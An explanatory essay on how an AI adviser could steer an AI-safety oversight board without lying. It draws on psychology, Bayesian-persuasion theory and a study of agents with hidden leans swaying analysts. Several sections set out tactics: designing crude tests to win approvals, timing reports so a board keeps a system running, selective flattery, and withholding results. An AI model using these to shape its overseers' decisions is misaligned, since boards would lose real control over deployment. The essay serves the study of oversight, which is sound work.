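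The conditions in these experiments were very different from those of an oversight board. The participants were members of the public writing short essays with nothing at stake, using tools the researchers had deliberately made one-sided. The researchers measured attitudes soon after the writing, so the experiments don't show whether the shift lasts for months or grows with repeated use. Board members know more about their subject and have to defend their votes to colleagues, which may protect them, but they would be using their adviser all year. It would also help if other teams repeated the result, since the two studies share several researchers and most of the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed came from the 2023 experiment.

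### Persuading oneself

In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students give short talks defending assigned views while other students listened. On two of three topics the speakers changed their opinions more than the listeners did, and Janis and King suspected that improvising their own arguments had helped. In *The Power of Self-Persuasion* (1999), Elliot Aronson argued that self-persuasion tends to be stronger and last longer than ordinary persuasion because people believe the reason to change came from inside them.

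If that is right, the member is most vulnerable to the adviser's influence when she works hardest. When she adds her own example to the adviser's paragraph, or explains the decision to a colleague in her own words, she produces her own argument for approval, and she won't be as suspicious of it as she might be of a salesman's.

*The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) lists five possible explanations for this. People may remember the arguments they have to make better than the ones they don't, or search only for points on their side. They may trust an argument more because they think it is theirs, or be good at picking the arguments that would convince someone like them. Or they may change their minds to escape the discomfort of having said something they don't believe, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance.

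Greenwald's own experiments showed that people's opinions can shift before they write anything. In the main one, 50 students learned which side they would have to defend in an essay about whether college should be general or specialised. They then judged ten arguments and gave their opinion, and the experiment ended before they wrote the essay. On a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favoured specialised education, students who expected to argue for it averaged 12.0 and those who expected to argue for general education averaged 9.4.

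In the same experiment, students who expected to defend their existing view mostly accepted arguments for it and rejected the others, but those who expected to argue against it accepted about as many arguments on each side. So a board might get a fairer reading of the file by asking a member who favours approval to prepare the case for refusal. Asking her to present the adviser's draft would probably have the opposite effect.

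Cognitive dissonance has had the most trouble with replication. The theory predicts that people who write an essay against their own view will change their minds more if they feel free to refuse, since people who had to write it have an excuse. One well-known experiment from 1983 found a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, with only ten students in each group. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated it with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They found no significant difference in attitudes between people who felt more free to choose and people who felt less free. Some psychologists think changes in laboratory settings, or in people, since the 1980s might explain the failure.

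But people in the replication who argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote about something neutral. Writing therefore seems to have an effect, even if dissonance is the wrong explanation. The feeling of free choice may also matter less than Aronson's account suggests.

The effect of improvisation on attitudes is also uncertain. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* reports that improvising arguments changed attitudes more than passive exposure only when the issue was important. *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change* found no relation between improvising and changing one's mind.

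Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the autocomplete experiments were not designed to find the exact mechanism. It could be dissonance, or people may work out what they believe by looking at what they have written, or they may find the tool's arguments easier to recall afterwards. Any of these would leave the member with a view she sincerely holds.

### Starting from someone else's draft

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgment to stay close to the first starting point a person encounters. Requarth describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence. They gave longer sentences after higher rolls, even though dice have nothing to do with guilt. In another experiment, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price swayed their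 valuations as much as it swayed the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly credited the property's features and their own professional judgment.

A draft decision contains many possible anchors. Suppose the adviser's draft requires the developer to monitor the system for 30 days. The member thinks this is too short and changes it to 60. If the draft had required 180 days, she might have thought that too long and settled on 120. In both cases she would remember overruling the adviser, even though the difference between 60 and 120 days came from the adviser's draft.

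Requarth's examples involve numbers that people chose or rolled without any AI. They don't show that a draft's whole line of argument can act as an anchor. The writers who reworded AI suggestions but kept the suggestions' main ideas make this plausible, though they may have kept those ideas because they agreed with them.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

A member who remembered which points came from the adviser could give them a second look, but often she won't remember. According to the standard theory of source memory, people infer where an idea came from rather than storing its source as a label. They rely on other features of the memory, such as where they were, what the words looked like and how much effort the idea took. When those clues are weak, they guess from how familiar or natural the idea feels. Psychologists call a wrong guess a source-monitoring error, or cryptomnesia when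 someone mistakes another person's idea for a new one of their own.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this with a chatbot in *The AI Memory Gap*. They asked 184 people for ideas on practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. People did each step sometimes alone and sometimes with the chatbot. About a week later, they saw their sentences again and said where the ideas had come from.

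| Who produced the idea? | Who wrote the sentence? | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| The person | The person | 92.4% |
| The person, with AI | The person, with AI | 79.3% |
| The person | The person, with AI | 64.0% |
| The person, with AI | The person | 37.7% |

The bottom row is closest to the case of a board member who takes an idea from a briefing and explains it in her own words. People in this position were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, and they usually claimed the AI's idea as their own. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was no higher when they were right.

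People may have inferred that an idea was theirs rather than falsely remembered it in a strong sense. They saw the finished sentence, not the original idea, and many said they had gone by its style. If a sentence sounded like them, they may have reasoned that the idea was theirs too. Zindulka and colleagues estimated that when people recognised a solution, they truly remembered the idea's source only about 39% of the time and otherwise guessed, with a slight preference for themselves. But the member would face the same misleading clue when she reread the decision she had edited. A fairly easy remedy is to have software record who suggested what, although somebody would have to look at the record.

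### Flattery, and trust that the adviser has earned

Requarth also describes a 1997 experiment in which B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. They told some players repeatedly that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had played. Compared with players who got neutral feedback, those players still felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought the computer more competent. Requarth reports that a March 2026 study in *Science* found that 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. People trusted the flattering answers more, and often called the flattering models objective or fair.

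To steer the member, an adviser would have to agree with her selectively, because agreeing with everything she said would not push her in any particular direction. It might tell her that her point about monitoring is central to the case, and give her question about the twelfth test a polite, brief answer. She would come away thinking that the monitoring point was her best idea. This is speculation, though plausible, because neither the 1997 experiment nor the one in *Science*, as Requarth describes them, tested whether selective praise can push a decision in a chosen direction.

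Trust can also grow without flattery. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed read the first four suggestions in full, came to believe in the tool, and then began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Some of this trust came from the tool's good prose, which made it sound like someone who had researched the subject. In the 2023 experiment, only 15% of the people who disagreed with the tool said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

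Not everyone reacts like this. Three of the 19 writers found the tool a nuisance throughout, and one of them, a trained writer, typed fast to stop it from making suggestions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, which is enough to spread the AI's bias, though they usually kept their own view.

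Trust based on accuracy is harder to resist than trust based on style, because it is mostly sensible. Suppose the adviser is scrupulous on 38 of the board's 40 decisions in a year and leans towards approval on the two closest ones. If the member re-examines five decisions chosen at random, there is a 76% chance that she picks neither of those two. Even if she picks one, she will probably find a recommendation that a reasonable person could have made, because the case was close. Her checks give her good evidence that the adviser is reliable on ordinary cases, but almost none about the cases where its lean could decide the vote.

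## Can true information alone steer a rational overseer?

The board member in the last section forgot where her ideas had come from, stayed close to the adviser's draft and trusted fluent prose. A colleague might make none of these mistakes, weigh evidence perfectly and know which way the adviser leans. The adviser can still get her to approve systems she would otherwise refuse, even if it tells her only true things.

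Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how far such influence can go. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. This kind of persuasion changes only what people know. Kamenica (2019) contrasts it with changing people's incentives, for instance by payments or threats, and with making an action easier to carry out.

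### A test designed to win approvals

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. The judge knows his goal. The numbers in the example apply equally well to a safety board.

Suppose 30 of every 100 systems that come before the board are safe, and nobody can tell from the applications which ones. Each system then has a 0.3 probability of being safe. The board approves a system if that probability is at least 0.5, which is the right standard if approving an unsafe system and refusing a safe one are equally bad. Without more information, the board refuses all 100.

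The adviser favours approval for every system, safe or not, and its job is to design the safety test. A test that revealed the truth would win only 30 approvals. So the adviser designs a cruder one, which passes every safe system and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. All 30 safe systems pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, and the other 40 fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system is safe once it has passed is

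(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

This just meets the board's standard, so the board approves all 60, even though it knows that only 30 of the 100 systems are safe and that the adviser chose the test to get approvals.

| Out of 100 systems | No test | Adviser's test | Fully revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Unsafe but approved | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Safe but refused | 30 | 0 | 0 |
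| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 | 100 |

The board's estimate of the probability that a system is safe still averages 0.3 after the test, since it is 0.5 for 60 of the 100 systems and 0 for the other 40. Bayes' rule requires the average to stay the same under any test whose design the board understands. But the board would refuse a system at 0.3 anyway, so the adviser loses nothing if the test lowers the estimate to 0. The adviser therefore designs the test to lower the estimate for 40 systems to 0, which allows the estimate for the other 60 to rise exactly to the approval threshold. If the test passed any more unsafe systems, the estimate for those that passed would fall below the threshold, and the board would approve nothing.

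By the same reasoning, when the board would otherwise refuse, the adviser can win approval for at most a share of systems equal to the prior probability of safety divided by the board's threshold. If that probability is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, the adviser can get 90% of systems approved. If the probability is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.9, the adviser can get only 33% approved, barely more than the 30% that would pass a fully revealing test. So true information steers a rational board most easily on close calls, and a board that demands strong evidence is fairly well protected. A board judging systems that could cause a catastrophe ought to have a threshold far above 0.5.

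The adviser's advantage also depends on the board being able to say only yes or no. If the board instead let a system reach 30% of users at a probability of 0.3, half of them at 0.5, and so on in proportion, average deployment would be 30% under any test, and the adviser would gain nothing by choosing a crude one. Approval in stages might remove part of this advantage.

In the original example, an adviser that favoured refusal would design a test that revealed nothing, and the board would refuse all 100 systems. Under the counterfactual test, 60 of the 100 decisions therefore depend on which outcome the adviser favours, although the board reasons perfectly and nobody has lied to it.

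### Why the adviser's record looks normal

Suppose the adviser's reports also give each system's probability of being safe, 50% if it passes and 0% if it fails. Years later, when the truth is known, an auditor finds that exactly half of the systems that passed were safe and none of those that failed were. The adviser is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often systems turn out to be safe. But the board was right about 70% of systems, the same share it would have got right with no adviser.

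An auditor who counted the two kinds of error separately would see that the board used to refuse 30 safe systems and now approves 30 unsafe ones. This would not prove that anything was wrong, since good advice might shift an overly cautious board in the same direction. The loss is the 30 extra correct decisions that a fully revealing test would have allowed, and the auditor can find it only by knowing that someone could have run a better test.

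The board may not do better over a long series of decisions. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a very similar case, in which a human has to answer many yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI that knows the answers wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible. The human knows how the AI chooses its messages. If the questions are independent, the AI's best strategy leaves the human with exactly as many right answers as guessing from the prior alone.

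A board that makes 40 decisions a year about systems that are each safe with probability 0.3 gets 28 right on average, with or without the adviser. The board can do better if the systems are related, for example because several share a component. One message then gives information about several systems, and the AI can't always bring each of them exactly to the threshold. But Yachbes and Tardos prove a limit on this improvement, which for this board is 34 correct decisions out of 40. An unbiased adviser could help the board get all 40 right.

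### Tests the board misunderstands

The board in the example knows how the test works, the adviser can't alter or hide the result, and there is only one adviser. Real boards often won't fully know how the test works. Suppose the board believes that the test passes one-seventh of unsafe systems, when it really passes five-sevenths. The board would think a system that passed was 75% likely to be safe. It would approve 80 systems in 100, and only 30 of those 80 would be safe.

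This is worse for the public than the original example, but easier to discover. The board expected three-quarters of the approved systems to be safe, but fewer than two-fifths were, so a calibration check would expose the problem once the outcomes were known. An adviser that wanted to pass such checks would do better to describe its crude test honestly.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the adviser can't distort results. They call this a strong assumption but argue that it often holds roughly. Major medical journals, for example, consider a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Tobacco companies that commission outside studies of smoking may find it costly to suppress the findings, but they can limit how precise the studies are. A safety board could require developers to register their tests in advance. That would stop them from hiding failures, but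 they could still register a test that few systems fail.

An adviser that can't commit to honest reporting has no more influence over a board that understands its strategy than one that can. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that their model gives an upper limit on what a persuader can gain from any form of communication. So even a dishonest adviser could expect at most 60 approvals in 100 from this board, as long as the board knew how dishonest the adviser was.

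Advisers can also influence a board by choosing when to report. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* describes a case in which the sender's best policy is to withhold information until the receiver's belief reaches a certain point, then release it at random. This keeps the receiver taking the actions the sender wants for longer. An adviser monitoring a deployed system could use a similar policy to keep the board from switching the system off.

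### What silence gives away

Many advisers already hold the results and can only choose which ones to show. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed people who must tell the truth but may withhold some of it, and reached a conclusion surprisingly favourable to the listener.

Suppose a safety test gives a score from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and the adviser can show the score or leave it out but can't change it. If the adviser showed only scores of 6 and above, a rational board would treat a missing score as a 3, the average of 1 through 5. An adviser holding a 4 or 5 would then gain by showing it. Missing scores would then average 2, so a 3 would be worth showing, and after that a 2. In the end the adviser can hide only a 1, and the board will infer a 1 whenever the score is missing.

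This argument depends on the board knowing that the score exists and that the adviser has it. The briefing in the last section left out a question that nobody on the board had thought of, so they could infer nothing from its absence. The board must also be suspicious enough when information is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been shown, unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information predicted fairly accurately how the receivers would react.

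A board has trouble learning from feedback because it may take years to find out whether a system was safe, and it may never find out what the adviser left out.

Silence also reveals nothing if the adviser has avoided learning the bad news. The crude test works because it leaves the adviser with no detailed results to hide. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that letting the adviser withhold the result doesn't change the outcome, as long as the board knows which test the adviser ran and can verify whatever the adviser reports. Demanding to see all the results therefore protects the board less than it seems to. The board should also ask which other tests the adviser could have run, and why it didn't run them.

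For the same reason, binding an adviser to a fixed procedure can make it less informative. If the adviser holds facts that the board could check, pressure to explain its silence may force it to reveal everything, while committing to a procedure in advance lets it reveal less. If the board can't check the adviser's statements, commitment helps by giving the board a reason to believe them. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* reports that laboratory subjects broadly behaved this way, though some who held verifiable information revealed more than the theory predicted.

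A board that doesn't know how selective its adviser is can try to work it out from experience. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user in this position. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and a chatbot looks at two facts, each more likely than not to point to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whichever best supports the user's opinion.

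Chandra and colleagues counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made this rarer, and so did letting the user suspect sycophancy and estimate how common it was. But even with both protections, a chatbot that was sycophantic in at least a fifth of its replies caused false certainty more often than an impartial one, though the increase was small in some cases. Selected truths misled a suspicious user more effectively than inventions did, probably because they leave fewer signs of sycophancy. The simulated chatbot flattered whatever opinion the user expressed, and an adviser that consistently favored one side might be easier to notice.

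### Adding a second adviser

The crude test is vulnerable to competition. A system that passes exactly meets the board's threshold for approval, so a second adviser who favoured refusal would need to raise only a little doubt. That adviser could run another test on the 60 systems that passed, and the board would refuse any that then looked worse. The first adviser would therefore have to design a sharper test from the start.

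Some laboratory evidence supports this. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye found that a single sender used a noisy test and that receivers acted on its results, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. When two competing senders revealed information in turn, they revealed more in total than the single sender did.

The theoretical results on competition are mixed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, find that competition tends to bring out more information if every sender can run any test, including one that builds on a rival's. But Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can either increase or reduce information when the available tests are limited. For example, if a developer runs only a crude test of its system, a rival who can't examine the system can do little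 to make up for what the test misses.

The board might also let advisers compete to be chosen. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), several senders commit to tests and the receiver then deals with only one of them. If the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, the receiver gets the full benefit of the information. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends the idea to conversations with several AI systems whose goals all differ from the user's. If some weighted mix of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's own, competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned AI would.

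That proviso could fail for a board that judges AI. If one adviser overrates AI by a little and another by a lot, no weighted average of the two is neutral. Trabelsi and colleagues found a pro-AI bias across many models, so buying advice from a second company may not be enough to correct for it.

### Who decides when the board has not investigated?

So far the board has understood all the evidence it received. But a board with six working days for each decision will sometimes have to take the adviser's word. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how a group can keep the right to decide and still lose control in this way. In one of their examples, external members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it.

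In their model, the board has probability E of learning enough to judge a case for itself, and the adviser has probability e. If the board knows enough, it does what it thinks best, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser knows enough, the board follows the recommendation, because it would probably do worse by guessing. So the adviser effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e. The table uses e = 0.9.

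| | E = 0.6 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The board decides for itself | 60% | 10% |
| The adviser effectively decides | 36% | 81% |
| Neither knows enough | 4% | 9% |

The adviser's real authority more than doubles, although it is no better informed than before and the board's legal powers are the same.

Aghion and Tirole's model also explains why E might fall even if nobody becomes lazy. If the board investigates, it gets the best outcome by its own standards. If it doesn't, it gets on average a fraction αe of that value, where α measures how well the adviser's preferred option serves the board. The gain from investigating is therefore proportional to 1 − αe. When α and e are both 0.5, investigating is worth 75% of the value of a good decision. When α is 0.95 and e is 0.9, it is worth about 15%. A sensible board will therefore spend less time checking a capable adviser that it trusts. Overload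 and urgent deadlines also reduce checking because they make it harder.

The adviser may still decide well. Suppose it would choose what the board would have chosen in 95% of cases. With 40 decisions a year and E at 0.1, the board would accept between one and two recommendations a year that it would have rejected if it had known more. With E at 0.6, it would accept fewer than one. The board may reasonably think the time it saves is worth this, unless the cases on which it and the adviser differ are the most dangerous ones.

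The board also follows an adviser blindly only if it expects this to be better than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole assume that each side's favourite project is at least acceptable to the other. But if some projects would do real harm, a board that knows very little can still keep some power by refusing to approve anything until the adviser supplies checkable evidence that rules out the harm.

Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in a less watchful superior, because subordinates who expect fewer interventions take more initiative. This advantage matters less if the adviser is an AI that works equally hard however often the board overrules it. A board that watched such an adviser less closely would lose control without getting much more initiative in return.

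The crude test also does more damage as E falls. Suppose the board, working alone, would discover the truth about 60% of systems and refuse the rest. It would decide 88% of cases correctly. If it checked only 10% itself and used the crude test for the others, it would decide 73% correctly. A fully rational board wouldn't cut its own work for an adviser whose tests were so uninformative, but it might for one that used crude tests only on the few closest cases.

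Relying on an adviser can make decisions worse even if the adviser is unbiased. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who rationally choose how much to investigate after hearing an AI's advice. If a system can only be safe or unsafe, advice never lowers the quality of the final decision, leaving aside the effort of investigating, but it can when there are three or more possibilities. For example, a system might be safe, dangerous in ordinary use, or dangerous only if someone steals it. Advice that seemed nearly to settle the matter could persuade a board to stop investigating before the advice was precise enough to replace the board's own work. More accurate advice therefore isn't always better, and a board should keep track of how much its members still investigate themselves.

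### Advisers that aim to please

An AI adviser may aim only to make the member happy with its answer, without favouring approval. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises about some fact that matters to them. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the person believes they are, so it tilts its advice towards what they would like to believe.

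People who underestimate the AI's incentive to flatter them mistake the flattery for information. Their political preferences then distort their beliefs about facts, and they become more polarised and more radical. Sophisticated people expect the flattery and correct for it, but they still learn less than they would from a plain answer, because the AI's messages vary less with the facts. For example, if the AI describes both moderate and serious risks as "manageable" to a member who hopes to approve, she may know it is flattering her but still can't tell which kind of risk she faces.

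Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, which is another reason for a board to keep its own expertise. Sophistication can help people interpret the advice but also make the advice itself worse. The distortion matters most when people's preferences and beliefs diverge, as they would for a member who would like to approve a system but suspects that it is unsafe. The usual worry about echo chambers is different, because there people hear what they already believe. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers can measure how far an AI's answers respond to the facts by varying users' stated preferences and prior beliefs separately. A board could try this by submitting the same file under several invented profiles.

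Experimental evidence suggests that flattery may do less damage in practice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The AI used flattering language and offered more considerations on the side that people already favoured. Yet on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most of the experts surveyed had predicted. One explanation, which fits a simple model in the paper, is that people who expect some flattery discount it and still learn from the rest of the advice.

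An adviser that flatters everyone is less likely to cause capture than one that consistently favors one direction. It would encourage each member's existing inclination, whether cautious or bold, so it would push the board in one direction only if most members already wanted to go there.

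## Why can't people tell by introspection?

Asking a board's members is the easiest way to check whether an adviser has swayed them, but they can only guess. The member who read about eleven passes before the one failure would sincerely say that she made up her own mind. But the board needs to know whether she would have voted differently if the briefing had opened with the failure, and she can't tell because she never read that version.

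### How people explain their own judgments

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people guess at the reasons for their own judgments far more often than they realise. On their view, people notice what they have concluded but not how they got there, so they infer a likely cause, much as they would for a stranger. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

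Nisbett and Wilson also described an experiment in which participants read the file of a woman applying to work as a counsellor. The researchers varied five facts about her and the situation, including whether she had good grades and whether she had spilled coffee in her interview. Participants rated her on several qualities and reported how much each fact had affected each rating. For most qualities, their reports bore little relation to the real effects. But the reports matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file and only imagined how such facts would affect them.

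Ratings of her intelligence were an exception. Participants knew what had affected those ratings, and so did the outsiders, probably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. So people's explanations may be most reliable when the real cause is also the obvious one. The board member would explain her vote by saying that the system passed eleven tests and had a sound monitoring plan. A stranger could have given the same explanation, and neither would have mentioned the order of the pages.

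Critics soon objected that this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) argued that Nisbett and Wilson's claim was too vague to refute, and that many of the experiments asked people for something they couldn't know. A shopper sees the stockings in only one arrangement, so only someone who watches many shoppers can tell that the pair on the right has an advantage. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) added that shoppers may have looked from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. In that case, a shopper who denied choosing by position was right about her own thinking.

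There is also evidence that people can report some of their thinking well. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) concluded that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they talk while they work, but are much less accurate when later asked for reasons they never attended to. Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose between options with several attributes, and found that participants could say fairly accurately how they had weighed the attributes.

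The claim that people can't see their own reasoning is therefore too strong, but this doesn't help the board much. Smith and Miller's point about the shopper also applies to the board member. She could accurately report every thought she had about page nine and still not know what she would have thought if that page had come first.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed 13% of the switches on the spot, and at most about a quarter if we count those who later said they had suspected something. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the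 woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this choice blindness. Most people who had noticed nothing said afterwards that they would certainly have spotted such a trick.

The choice of face had no consequences, and the man may have liked the earrings once he saw them. Still, the experiment shows that people can explain a choice fluently and sincerely and be wrong about why they made it.

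Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people about political issues, secretly changed some of their answers to the opposite side, and asked them to confirm the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. Their opinions moved towards the false answers and had not fully moved back a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who also had to give arguments for the answers, which fits the evidence on self-persuasion. A second experiment, with 232 people, produced the same pattern. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but those more involved in politics did not.

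An AI adviser that keeps a board's records might have a similar effect. If it wrongly recorded a member as saying in March that isolated failures were acceptable, she might believe the record and start defending that view. This is speculation. The board could check the entry against a recording, but she would first have to suspect a mistake.

### Bias as other people's problem

A member could know about all these experiments and assume they describe her colleagues but not her. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) found that people thought themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, a pattern they called the bias blind spot. In one of their studies, students compared themselves with their peers on good qualities. The researchers then explained that most people overrate themselves when they do this. Of the students who had rated themselves above average, 63% said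 their ratings were accurate and another 13% thought they had been too modest.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) traced the blind spot to the evidence people use. We judge other people's bias by what they do, but look for our own by introspection, and we take not feeling biased as a sign that we aren't. Participants who first read an article about the limits of introspection did not claim to be less biased than others. That is encouraging, although people can know they might be biased without knowing in which direction.

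Knowing that a method is biased may not help either. Hansen, Pronin and colleagues (2014) had people rate paintings while seeing the artists' names. Participants accepted that this was a biased way to judge paintings, yet considered their own ratings objective. The same tendency might explain why warnings didn't help people who wrote with biased autocomplete, most of whom didn't think it had influenced them.

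### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The most direct test of this so far is an experiment Anthropic published in October 2026. For *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative that had to decide whether to offer its advisory service to every farm or discontinue it. They worked with Claude Code for about an hour, then submitted an estimate of the service's effect and a recommendation.

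*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions each analyst had to make along the way: whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, whether to compare farms by their levels or by how they changed over time, which farms the estimate should cover, and whether large farms should count for more. A competent analyst could defend either option in each case.

For each decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, falsify nothing and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The agent was therefore much like the honest adviser with an arbitrary lean discussed earlier.

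Participants followed the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Herdagdelen and colleagues also registered four effects they planned to estimate, though 17 participants had already started.

| What the agent's lean might affect | Estimated effect, in percentage points | p-value | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option people chose on the four analytical decisions | +72 | < 0.001 | Yes |
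| Which final recommendation people made | +17 | 0.069 | No |
| Whether people made a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate | +23 | 0.110 | No |
| Whether people abandoned a side they had already taken | +53 | < 0.001 | Yes |

On average, people chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points.

With 50 participants, the study was big enough to detect an effect that large, but not to reliably detect a moderate one. Each person made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation. If the coin put 25 people on each side, a 17-point difference is about four people. So the lean on the recommendation may or may not have had a real effect, and the 23-point estimate may also reflect a real effect or none.

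The agent may not have needed to influence the recommendation directly. The cooperative wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The choice of measure and method could decide whether an estimate reached that threshold. The leans on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and the difference is only about ten people, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, an analyst could think hard about the final recommendation and still reach the one the coins had made likely. Similarly, a board member might guard her vote carefully after letting the adviser decide how to count a failed test.

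Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected the coin flips, according to Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*. According to KIberblick, people who followed the agent's lean every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

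Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in their justifications, so a reader would rarely learn that it had played any part. This doesn't show that the other 85% were unaware of its influence. An analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason for using that measure, even if she remembers well who suggested it. Almost half of the participants also did not rate the recommendation as more their own.

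### Were the analysts persuaded, or did they go along?

A persuaded analyst considered the agent's case and came to believe it. An analyst who went along let the agent choose because either option was defensible and she had an hour to finish. Herdagdelen and colleagues couldn't tell how often each happened, because both would produce the same 86%.

There is some evidence for each. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks like going along. The agent also stated its side first on 77% of the decisions, often before the analyst probably had a view. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. Persuasion seems a better explanation there, though some people may just have wanted to avoid an argument. The 60% is probably based on fairly few decisions, since the agent usually spoke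 first.

An analyst who repeats the agent's arguments wasn't necessarily persuaded by them. She may have just gone along with the agent and needed a reason to write down. People can come up with a reason after making a choice, as they did in the experiments on choice blindness. One way to tell the difference would be to question the analysts again a week later, with a capable critic arguing for the other option. Analysts who had been persuaded should be able to defend the choice, while those who had only gone along might give it up easily.

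An analyst who sees an agent write better code than she can has some reason to trust its other suggestions. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But good code is no evidence that the agent's advice on a judgment call is right when a coin flip decided that advice, and the analysts couldn't tell which parts of the advice deserved their trust.

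These results may not carry over to a real board. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, which an ordinary adviser might not do. The study used one task with synthetic data, and the outcome had no real consequences for anyone. The participants knew the methods but not the farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Neither experience nor education reliably reduced the effect, according to IT之家, but a modest benefit could easily go undetected in a sample of 50.

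An adviser can have a preference even without such instructions. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it one, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If all 50 analysts had worked with that agent, most would probably have made the same choices, and each might have taken the others' agreement as a sign of their own good judgment.

### Slow influence and satisfied users

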